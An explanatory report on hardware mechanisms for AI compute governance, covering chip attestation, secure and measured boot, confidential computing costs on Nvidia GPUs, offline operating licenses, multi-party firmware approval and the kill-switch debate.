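# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI governance and tamper resistance in cloud data centers

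## What hardware-enabled mechanisms are and where they sit in an AI data center

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into or around an AI chip that let someone other than the chip's user check or limit what the user does with it. These chips are accelerators, processors specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data center GPUs or Google's TPUs. A company training a leading AI model may run a hundred thousand of them together. A government might want to know how much computation went into that model, and an exporter might want to confirm that the chips it sold are still in the country it sold them to. At present, both must rely largely on what the chips' owner reports. A hardware-enabled mechanism would provide evidence from the hardware itself or enforce a limit on the user.

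AI governance proposals target chips because they are physical objects and only a handful of firms make the advanced ones, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for these chips could leave nearly all other computing unaffected. The paper counts network cards and switches as hardware, along with accelerators. Some mechanisms that need only a software update also count as hardware-enabled under its definition, provided the update relies on security features already in the chip.

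Ordinary devices already contain such mechanisms. An iPhone only installs applications that Apple has authorized. Many multiplayer games use the Trusted Platform Module, a small component in the player's computer, to prevent cheating, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites all three as precedents. Intel sells another such mechanism, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock functions of a chip they already have.

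Hardware-enabled mechanisms also have a bad precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in back door that let government agencies access private voice messages. Worries about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts the chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, to show how much the value of these mechanisms depends on their design.

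### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. Many proposals begin with firmware because whoever controls it has a great deal of control over what the device reports about itself.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

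A digital signature relies on two long, mathematically linked numbers called the private key and the public key. The holder of the private key uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that this holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use the public key to forge a signature.

Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, combines the three. The manufacturer hashes its firmware and signs the hash. The computer stores the matching public key where an attacker cannot easily change it. Each time it starts, the computer hashes the firmware it is about to load, checks the signature against that hash, and halts if the check fails.

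A chip can also use its own private key to sign a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it, which is called attestation. These statements can be trusted only while the key stays inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues illustrate this with location checks. An owner who read the key could load it onto a second device somewhere else, and that device would then respond to the checks as if it were the first chip. The component that holds the key is therefore a root of trust, meaning that all later security checks depend on it.

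This is an unusual requirement for a chip, because much of hardware security was developed to protect users from outsiders. Here, the user may be the attacker and may have physical possession of the chip.

### Verifying and enforcing

Some mechanisms produce evidence about how someone has used a chip (verification), while others prevent a use (enforcement). The CNAS working paper describes a clear example of each. In location verification, a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place, and the response time sets a maximum distance between the two. This can establish that a chip is not in China without revealing exactly where it is. In offline licensing, a chip needs a signed license to operate, and the chip's work gradually uses up that license. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

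Many designs could either provide evidence about how chips are used or restrict that use. For example, hardware that determines which chips are connected can report a cluster's size to a regulator, or it can cap that size so that exported chips cannot be used to train a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring and verification both provide evidence. Monitoring detects what chips are doing, and verification proves a particular claim about it.

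The choice between evidence and prevention is partly political. Evidence has no effect until someone acts on it, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a role for enforcement where punishment does not deter, as with a terrorist group that is indifferent to it or a state strong enough to resist it. But enforcement gives whoever writes the rules power over other people's machines. The paper argues that hardware configured only to verify would give states no coercive power they lack today. It also describes a middle option, the binding commitment, in which an owner voluntarily puts its chips under a rule it cannot lift for a set period, and outsiders can check that the rule is in place.

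Neither kind can reveal what the user intends. A chip searching a program for security holes performs the same computation whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them.

### From chip to hall

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack introduced in 2024, is a convenient example of how a modern AI data center is put together. Its basic unit is the GPU, a package that joins processor silicon to stacks of fast memory. The GPU runs its own firmware and has its own security hardware and counters. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, Nvidia's earlier H100 chip already tracks arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic over its connections and power use. Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest starting point against someone determined to cheat.

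Four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs) sit in a tray, a flat server that slides into the rack. The rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, and nine trays of switches. The switches connect all 72 GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between chips, so the GPUs can work almost as one machine. The rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A hall contains many such racks, along with the power supply, the cooling plant and the network that joins the racks into a cluster.

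The network card matters for governance because it carries data between the tray and the rest of the data center. It can encrypt that traffic and is a natural place to observe or restrict it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a custom card could serve an entire server as an early Guarantee Processor, their name for a small auditable processor that monitors an accelerator and checks that agreed rules are followed. But a card has information only about the devices directly connected to it. In an NVL72, the NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs does not pass through the network cards, so a monitor on the card would miss most of what those chips exchange.

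The management controller is a small separate computer on the tray's circuit board that keeps running when the main processors are off. The operator's staff can use it to switch the tray on and off remotely, read its temperature and power draw, and install firmware. The controller could supply useful evidence, but it also gives privileged access to the machine and belongs to the operator, whose conduct may be in question.

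Designers have proposed mechanisms at each of these levels. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread small security blocks across the silicon; by Ansari's account, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Petrie and colleagues' main design places a Guarantee Processor beside the accelerator and seals both inside a protective enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* leaves existing chips unchanged and adds devices around them, which requires guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring. The building's electricity meter is the coarsest instrument. It can show that a large cluster is running, but power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation.

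Mechanisms placed further from the chip can be deployed sooner. A change to the chip's design can take years to reach production, and factories keep making chips without the mechanism in the meantime. But the further a mechanism is from the chip, the more it depends on who controls the data center.

### The parties

The chip maker designs the accelerator and usually holds the private keys that sign its firmware, so anyone who relies on those signatures also relies on the maker. Outsiders cannot easily check that the finished silicon matches the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that no single one gives enough protection.

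The operator runs the data center and has physical custody of the chips. Its staff install the servers, replace failed parts and decide who enters the hall. Tenants rent the chips over a network and never touch them. They often have secrets to keep from the operator, such as a model's weights. Confidential computing exists largely for tenants' benefit. It runs a workload in a protected area of the processor that the operator cannot read.

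In much of this literature, the party that makes a claim about its own computing is called the prover. The verifier is the party that wants evidence for the claim, which could be a regulator, a customer or another state. In a rented cluster, the prover might be the tenant or the operator, and the two may want to reveal different things.

The host state, the country where the data center stands, can order an operator to let officials in, to keep quiet or to surrender the hardware. Petrie and colleagues recommend chips that wipe their memory when they detect tampering, partly as a precaution against seizure by an untrusted government.

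One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs TPUs, operates the data centers that house them and trains its own models there. The operator and the user are then the same company, so their interests don't differ and the operator can't independently vouch for the user.

### How the idea developed

In October 2023, when the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports to China, it also asked for technical proposals to limit the training of large AI models on exported chips. It suggested it might exempt chips with such features from the controls. Two reports followed in January 2024. In a report for CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" and found that commercial chips already had much of the necessary functionality. They estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months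 to four years, and that physical security would be the hardest part. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, addressed the exemption directly. They proposed offline licensing and the "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside.

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), appeared that August. An early statement of it, the *Memo* (2024), set two requirements. First, there should be no technically feasible way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. Second, decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published a longer version, the *Interim Report*, the same month.

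David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency originated the concept. He imagined chips that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. By April 2025, Dalrymple and his co-authors had concluded that key parts of this were probably out of reach for early versions. Many rules are too hard to define precisely enough for a chip to check, and nobody could justify trusting an untried device that much without occasional inspections. Those inspections require a register of where the chips are. The revised proposal treats verification alone as a full alternative to built-in enforcement.

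Hardware development has fallen behind the memo's goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering of computation, including the flexHEG design, among ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype.

### Covert and overt adversaries

In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism, including a company evading a regulation. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary breaks them openly. The January 2024 CNAS report builds on this distinction to define three settings.

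- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. A large cloud company reporting its training runs to its own regulator would be an example, since a scandal would probably cost it more than a hidden run could earn.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Two rival states that have agreed to limit training would be in this position.
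- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A military laboratory using smuggled chips, beyond the reach of the exporting country's courts, would fit.

The same chips can pass from one setting to another. The CNAS working paper recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The smuggler had a strong reason to leave no trace on the chips while they were in Malaysia, but their new owners had much less reason to avoid leaving one.

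Three terms describe how hardware can stand up to someone who has it in hand:

- Tamper-evident hardware keeps a lasting sign that someone interfered with it.
- Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult and costly.
- Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and acts on it, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

Tamper evidence may be enough against a covert adversary if someone inspects the chips, as Yonadav Shavit argued in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. A verifier who examines a random sample therefore needs to catch only one chip from each large training run. Ansari also takes nuclear inspection as the model and considers absolute tamper-proofing the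 wrong standard. An overt adversary, however, will break the seal and keep computing. Stopping one requires tamper resistance or tamper response, and CNAS found that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

*Embedded Off-Switches* describes direct physical control of data centers as the most straightforward way to govern computing, but notes that commercial and strategic pressures often put powerful chips where oversight is limited. How strong a mechanism must be depends on who holds the hardware and who must be able to trust the evidence. Google's checks on its own servers are comparatively easy because Google also guards the chips. Customers hold their iPhones, but Apple only has to satisfy itself. Reassuring a rival state about a data center is much harder, because the party being checked guards the building and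 the evidence has to persuade a state that may trust neither the operator nor the chip maker.

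## How a chip proves its identity and the software it runs

Without attestation, a tenant must rely on the operator's claims about what is at the other end of the network connection. The operator could substitute an older chip, load altered firmware, or run software that imitates a GPU's replies. Attestation lets the tenant, or any other verifier, check for these deceptions without trusting the operator. The evidence builds up in stages, starting in the factory.

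### The key and its certificate

During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. Fuses are tiny links in the silicon that can't be reset once blown, so the key is permanent. According to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a 2026 post on Nvidia's technical blog, software, firmware and the host server have no access to the key.

An imitation GPU could have a valid key pair of its own, so the maker also has to vouch for its chips' keys. It does this with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. The maker usually uses its main key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to sign the chip's certificate. A verifier who has the maker's main public key can check every certificate in this chain.

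This arrangement gives the maker a lot of power. If the maker certified a key that was not inside any chip, by mistake or under government orders, anyone holding that key could sign reports for a nonexistent GPU, and those reports would pass the checks described below.

### Secure boot and rollback protection

The key identifies the chip but not the software it runs. The first control on that software is secure boot, a signature check that runs when a device starts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works in two recent generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). The root of trust on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware, and other hardware then prevents anyone from modifying the loaded firmware until the next reset.

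The rest of the server goes through a similar sequence. The motherboard's firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, that program loads the system's core, and the core checks the drivers that control each device. Each layer relies on the one before it, so the first layer has to be especially hard to change. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends an unchangeable hardware module for this role. Software and firmware are relatively easy to modify, and a module with little code gives attackers less to work with.

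A valid signature does not expire. If version 6 of some firmware has a security hole that version 7 repairs, an attacker can reinstall version 6, and the maker's signature on it will still be valid. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the usual remedy, rollback protection, in *Part II* of their series on flexHEG. The device keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number. Once the stored number reaches 6, the device rejects version 6 despite its signature.

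According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta V100, but the on-die root of trust and measured boot needed for attestation arrived only with Hopper. A verifier therefore cannot get the same evidence from the A100, which belongs to the preceding Ampere generation.

### Measuring each component

Secure boot covers only software that the maker has signed, and Nvidia does not sign a tenant's training program. Measurement lets any software run but keeps a record of it. Before each component runs, the component already running calculates and records the new component's hash.

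The hashes go into a register, a small storage location in the hardware that software can update but cannot overwrite. The register starts at zero when the machine restarts, and each new measurement changes it according to a fixed rule:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a simplified one that multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. A server loads its firmware, then a driver, then a training program. The table compares a start with the original software to one in which someone has altered the driver, changing its measurement from 583 to 126.

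| Component | Honest measurement | Honest register | Measurement after alteration | Register after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Driver | 583 | 217 | 126 | 760 |
| Training program | 907 | 634 | 907 | 467 |

With the original driver, the second step gives 31 × 214 + 583 = 7217, so the register holds 217. The training program then gives 31 × 217 + 907 = 7634, so the register ends at 634. With the altered driver, the second step gives 6760, so the register holds 760. The training program is unchanged, but it starts from a different number, so the register ends at 467. Each value depends on all the earlier ones. It also depends on the loading order, so loading the original three components with the last two swapped would give 354.

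An altered driver cannot erase its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before the driver started running. It can only add measurements that bring the register back to the expected value. This is easy with the toy rule, where recording 074 in place of 907 gives 31 × 760 + 74 = 23634, which restores 634. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a measurement would take about 2^256 guesses, far more than any computer could make.

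The final value means little to a verifier who has never seen it before, so the machine also sends a log that lists each component and its measurement. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the register, the log is complete and in the right order. Any change to the log would produce a mismatch, so the verifier does not need to trust the machine that sent it.

### The challenge, the report and the check

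An operator could save a good report, install altered firmware, and then send the old report to anyone who asked. To prevent this, the verifier starts each check by sending the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip includes this number in its report alongside the measurements and signs the whole report. The verifier can then detect an old report because it contains the wrong number.

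The verifier then follows the report's certificates up to the maker's main key and confirms that the maker has not revoked any of them. It checks the signature, looks for its own random number in the report, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Nvidia publishes the expected values for its GPUs in a "reference integrity manifest" and runs an online service that checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the server's Intel or AMD processor. Nvidia also supplies software that lets customers check GPU reports themselves without relying on the online service, but the certificates still come from Nvidia.

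Attestation has a practical effect when something valuable depends on the result. In one arrangement that Nvidia describes, a model arrives at the server encrypted, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only after the hardware passes attestation. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, wants to make this kind of condition portable through a proposed open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties model weights to approved hardware. The proposal is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

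### Keeping the operator out

A successful check shows what software started, but it does not stop the operator from reading or changing the machine's memory afterward. Tenants usually work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a separate server. The operator runs these virtual machines with software called a hypervisor, which can normally read everything inside them, including model weights, prompts and answers.

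Confidential computing blocks this route on the CPU first. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects attempts to alter that memory. This creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that a remote user can verify through attestation before sending it any secrets.

The CPU's protection does not automatically extend to other devices, such as GPUs. In Nvidia's solution, described by Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret session key when the virtual machine starts. The two then exchange data through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the operator can read but that contains only encrypted data. Both ends also keep count of the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message if someone sends it again.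 The GPU runs the tenant's programs only after attestation succeeds, and a reset destroys the session keys.

The GPU also restricts access that data center staff normally have. The server's management controller can get only basic information about the card's health, and the chip's debugging port is disabled. The operator can still cut the power or the network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the design defends against, which is a serious omission when the operator has physical possession of the chips.

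Confidential mode also disables the performance counters, because their readings could reveal what a tenant is doing. This makes governance harder, since the counters are among the obvious sources for estimating how much training a chip has done. Petrie and Aarne identify a similar conflict over memory. Some designs would add a device that reads the GPU's memory to check the workload, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks outside devices from doing so. The protections that keep a cloud operator from spying on tenants also block a regulator's monitor, unless the monitoring software runs inside the protected area or the chip maker provides an exception.

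### What current accelerators support

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's confidential computing as an early-access product that worked within a single server, which they thought limited its immediate use. Support has since grown considerably. Generations differ mainly in how many GPUs can share a protected area and whether the links between those GPUs are encrypted.

| Nvidia platform | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
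|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 8 GPUs in one server | Unencrypted in the 8-GPU mode |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink connections unencrypted on Hopper to improve performance, so someone able to tap those links could read the traffic. Blackwell removed that weakness. The Vera Rubin rack goes further by treating all its processors and the links between them as one protected domain, according to Nvidia's product page.

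NVIDIA's newest systems, Vera Rubin, became generally available on Amazon's cloud on December 1, 2026 (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and Lambda among the providers adopting them. However, a cloud company may not offer confidential computing even on chips that support it.

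Another option, Confidential Bare Metal, appeared on October 21, 2026 (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). It gives an AI company a dedicated server on someone else's premises. The AI company operates and attests the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the protected area. This suits a developer that wants to place its most valuable models in data centers in many countries without handing over the weights.

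Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* specifies that, in one of the company's standard designs, all the GPUs in a server must run in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. So an operator using that design cannot split a server between a confidential tenant and an ordinary one.

Jobs that span many servers are harder. Network cards normally move data straight into and out of GPU memory, which is essential for fast training across a cluster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a B200 system on which confidential mode blocks this direct path, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. A newer standard called TDISP would restore the direct path by letting a virtual machine bring both the network card and the GPU into the protected area. It needs support from the processors, devices and drivers involved,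 which the tested system did not yet have. The paper did not measure how much this longer route slows a large training run, which is an important unknown.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off, keeping the disks, models and GPUs the same. They assumed the system was secure and measured only the performance overhead.

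| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| The same eight-GPU setup with short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

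The calculations barely slow down. The delays arise where data or commands cross a protected boundary. Starting one piece of work on the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, and a model may need nearly 200 such starts to produce each word fragment. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. Much of the 34–39% penalty, however, arose because the GPU sat idle while it waited for each result to reach the CPU. Moving that transfer into the background almost eliminated the loss.

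The other main overhead comes from encrypting the links between GPUs, and software cannot remove it. Encryption reduced the capacity of these links by roughly 10 to 18%. GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly, while running a finished model involves less of this traffic, especially when the model's answers are long.

Nvidia's own tests support this. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its tests of a large Qwen model on a B300 server show losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen settings reached 98%.

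Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost from hardware guarantees in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from the top. By that estimate, well-tuned confidential computing is already cheap enough for many companies that serve models to customers. A regulator who wanted evidence about training would be asking developers to accept a considerably higher cost, which could be higher still for a job spread over thousands of servers.

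### Signed records of a training run

An attestation report covers the software that a machine loads when it starts, but a training run lasts for weeks and reads in enormous amounts of data. To support a claim about the whole run, the machine has to keep signing throughout.

EQTY Lab, a company that builds tools for verifying AI systems, has a working method for proving what software a machine runs, and Mithril Security has pursued a similar one. As Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY Lab's method, the hardware keys in the CPU and GPU first sign a record of the initial software together with a new session key. The session key then signs any code or data the machine loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can trace each entry back through the session key to the hardware.

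Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model only on one licensed dataset. The auditor would hash the dataset and the training program, and look for the same hashes in the signed log. An extra entry would show that the machine had loaded something else. The developer would also need to sign a hash of the finished weights inside the protected area. Otherwise, it could give the auditor an accurate record of one run and release a model from another.

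The number of records grows with the cluster. A run on 100,000 GPUs, at eight per server, would involve 12,500 servers, each with its own keys and log. The auditor would need to confirm that those logs fit together as one run and account for the data that passed between servers.

Developers may also refuse to hand over commercially sensitive code and data. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the audit inside the protected area. A certificate signed with the session key would show that the workload passed without revealing the details. The hard part is then writing a check that reliably recognizes a forbidden workload.

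These records also depend on the developer's cooperation, because a developer could start the same GPUs with different software and keep no log. Petrie and Aarne think software that keeps such records could be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it, but probably not against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access.

### Gaps in the evidence

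A correct measurement shows that the software matches a known copy, but someone still has to examine that copy to find out whether it is safe. A program with a serious security hole, or one written to do harm, can still produce the expected hash. Attestation also normally happens once, at startup, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker takes over the program while it is running. Many programs take instructions from files they read later, so a verifier who checks only the program may miss what determined its behavior.

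Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A developer with 100,000 GPUs could provide accurate records for 60,000 of them and use the rest for a secret run. Checking the signatures on those records would not expose the other 40,000 chips. A GPU could also spend one week on an attested job and the next on an unrecorded one. To rule this out, a verifier needs a complete list of the chips and some way to account for their time.

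A signature does not reveal where the chip is. The key identifies the chip, and it produces equally valid signatures in Malaysia and in China. An operator could also forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip in another building and pass back the reply. Tying a report to a particular data center requires separate evidence, such as the timing of the reply or a trusted device on the site.

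## How hardware can limit use: licenses, approved updates and counts of computation

Attestation does not stop an operator from starting a chip with different software and reporting nothing. Limiting what the operator does requires the chip itself to block some work. The bluntest method is an operating license, a signed permission that expires. Without a valid license, the chip stops or slows down.

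### What a license contains and how the chip checks it

Both January 2024 reports proposed licenses. CNAS wanted a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, if the rules required one, its license were up to date. Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested building on counters that the H100 already has. As Ansari describes the idea, extra logic would let a license set a maximum count for them.

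*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest form of licensing that a firmware update might add to chips already in use. Each license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

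After secure boot, the chip looks for a license in its memory and checks four things:

- The license names this chip.
- The serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.
- The allowance is a plausible number (a negative one would fail, for example).
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the license passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work. Each cycle reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If there is none, the chip reports an error and does not compute.

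Checking that the license names the chip stops an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one license, and checking the serial number stops the owner from using the same license forever. The chip must keep its record of used licenses in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Chips with rollback protection have some such memory, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are free. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits and a five-year working life would need licenses that last a month. The chip also loses the rest of its current license when someone switches it off.

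Petrie thinks the chip maker should not decide who gets a license, because refusing customers is bad publicity. But the regulator's key is stored in firmware that the maker signs, so the maker, or anyone who stole its signing key, could still release firmware that ignores licenses.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for a firmware license would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought this was probably easier than what Nvidia did in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs and had to distinguish mining from other work. The main weakness of a firmware license is physical attack, but Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

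His later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check into the silicon. Thousands of small security blocks each control a minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right, and each block needs its own license. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats stopping a state that openly attacks its chips as a more ambitious goal.

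Each block also generates a fresh random number whenever it needs a license, and accepts only a license that the issuer has signed for that number. The same method stops an operator from reusing an old attestation report. With it, the block needs no permanent record of used licenses. The block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

### Delivering licenses to offline machines

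A chip does not need an internet connection to receive a license. The owner can collect the chips' ID numbers, send them to the regulator by email or through a website, and carry the signed license files into the building. This matters for air-gapped data centers, which are kept off outside networks for security. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

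A data diode alone works for licenses with serial numbers, because the regulator can write those licenses in advance. The embedded blocks have to send their random numbers out first, so a diode alone does not work for them. That message is only about 10 kilobytes, but the security staff of an air-gapped site may object to any outgoing data.

If the regulator writes licenses in advance, an owner can stockpile them and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attestation that a chip has used up its old licenses before issuing more. An owner could also save up allowance by leaving chips idle, since a count of cycles measures use, not calendar time. Petrie and Aarne would require usage reports to address this. A secure clock inside the device would also solve it.

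### How long a license should last

A regulator that discovers a danger wants licenses to expire quickly, while an operator wants them to last through any interruption in the supply of new ones. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips in constant use, with renewal dates spread evenly, and the regulator stops issuing licenses.

| License length | Licenses issued per day | Average time until a chip stops | Time until the last chip stops |
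|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 33,000 | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | About 3,300 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | About 1,100 | 45 days | 90 days |

Computers can issue the licenses, so their number is a smaller concern than an outage at the licensing authority. Large training runs already cope with scattered failures. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. A failure at the licensing authority would be worse, because it could stop every chip in the cluster within one license period. For the embedded blocks, Petrie suggests licenses that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup.

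License length also limits how long operators can delay installing new firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. If a researcher finds a security hole in version 6, the authority can issue licenses that require version 7. Chips without the update will then stop working when their current licenses run out. With three-month licenses, an operator can delay the update for up to three months.

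A chip that only provides evidence does not need such pressure, because its attestation includes the version of the rules it is running, and a verifier can reject an old version.

### Updates that need several signatures

On most devices, only the manufacturer approves new firmware. This gives one company, or a government that can give it orders, control over the rules on every chip. Petrie and Aarne instead propose a k-of-n rule, under which the device holds the public keys of n parties and installs an update only if at least k of them have signed it.

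Suppose five states, A to E, each hold a key, and an update needs signatures from three of them. The device hashes the update and then counts the valid signatures from different states on its list.

| Signatures on the update | Valid signatures counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 3 | Installed |
| A twice, and B | 2 | Rejected |
| A, B and a state not on the list | 2 | Rejected |

k also determines how many parties it takes to block an update. An update fails once n − k + 1 parties refuse to sign, which is three states in this example. If k is four, two states can block a change, and if k is five, any one state can. A high k protects against an abusive majority and against stolen keys, since a thief would need k of them. But it also makes the system fragile. If k is five, losing a single key would permanently freeze the rules, including any security holes in them.

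Petrie and Aarne would vary the approval threshold with the type of update. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might require a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might require a supermajority. An update can also change the list of signers, so if a simple majority were enough for every update, three states out of five could remove the other two.

Signatures show who approved an update, but not whether the same signers also approved a different one. Three states could secretly sign a second update and install it only on chips they can reach. Petrie and Aarne think ruling this out would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds a signing key.

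### The kill-switch objection

Whoever issues the chips' operating licenses can stop the chips from running by withholding new ones. Critics reasonably call this a kill switch. They also worry about hidden backdoors.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with US export restrictions. Washington had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. The regulator cited a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, as well as calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. That May, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would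 require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

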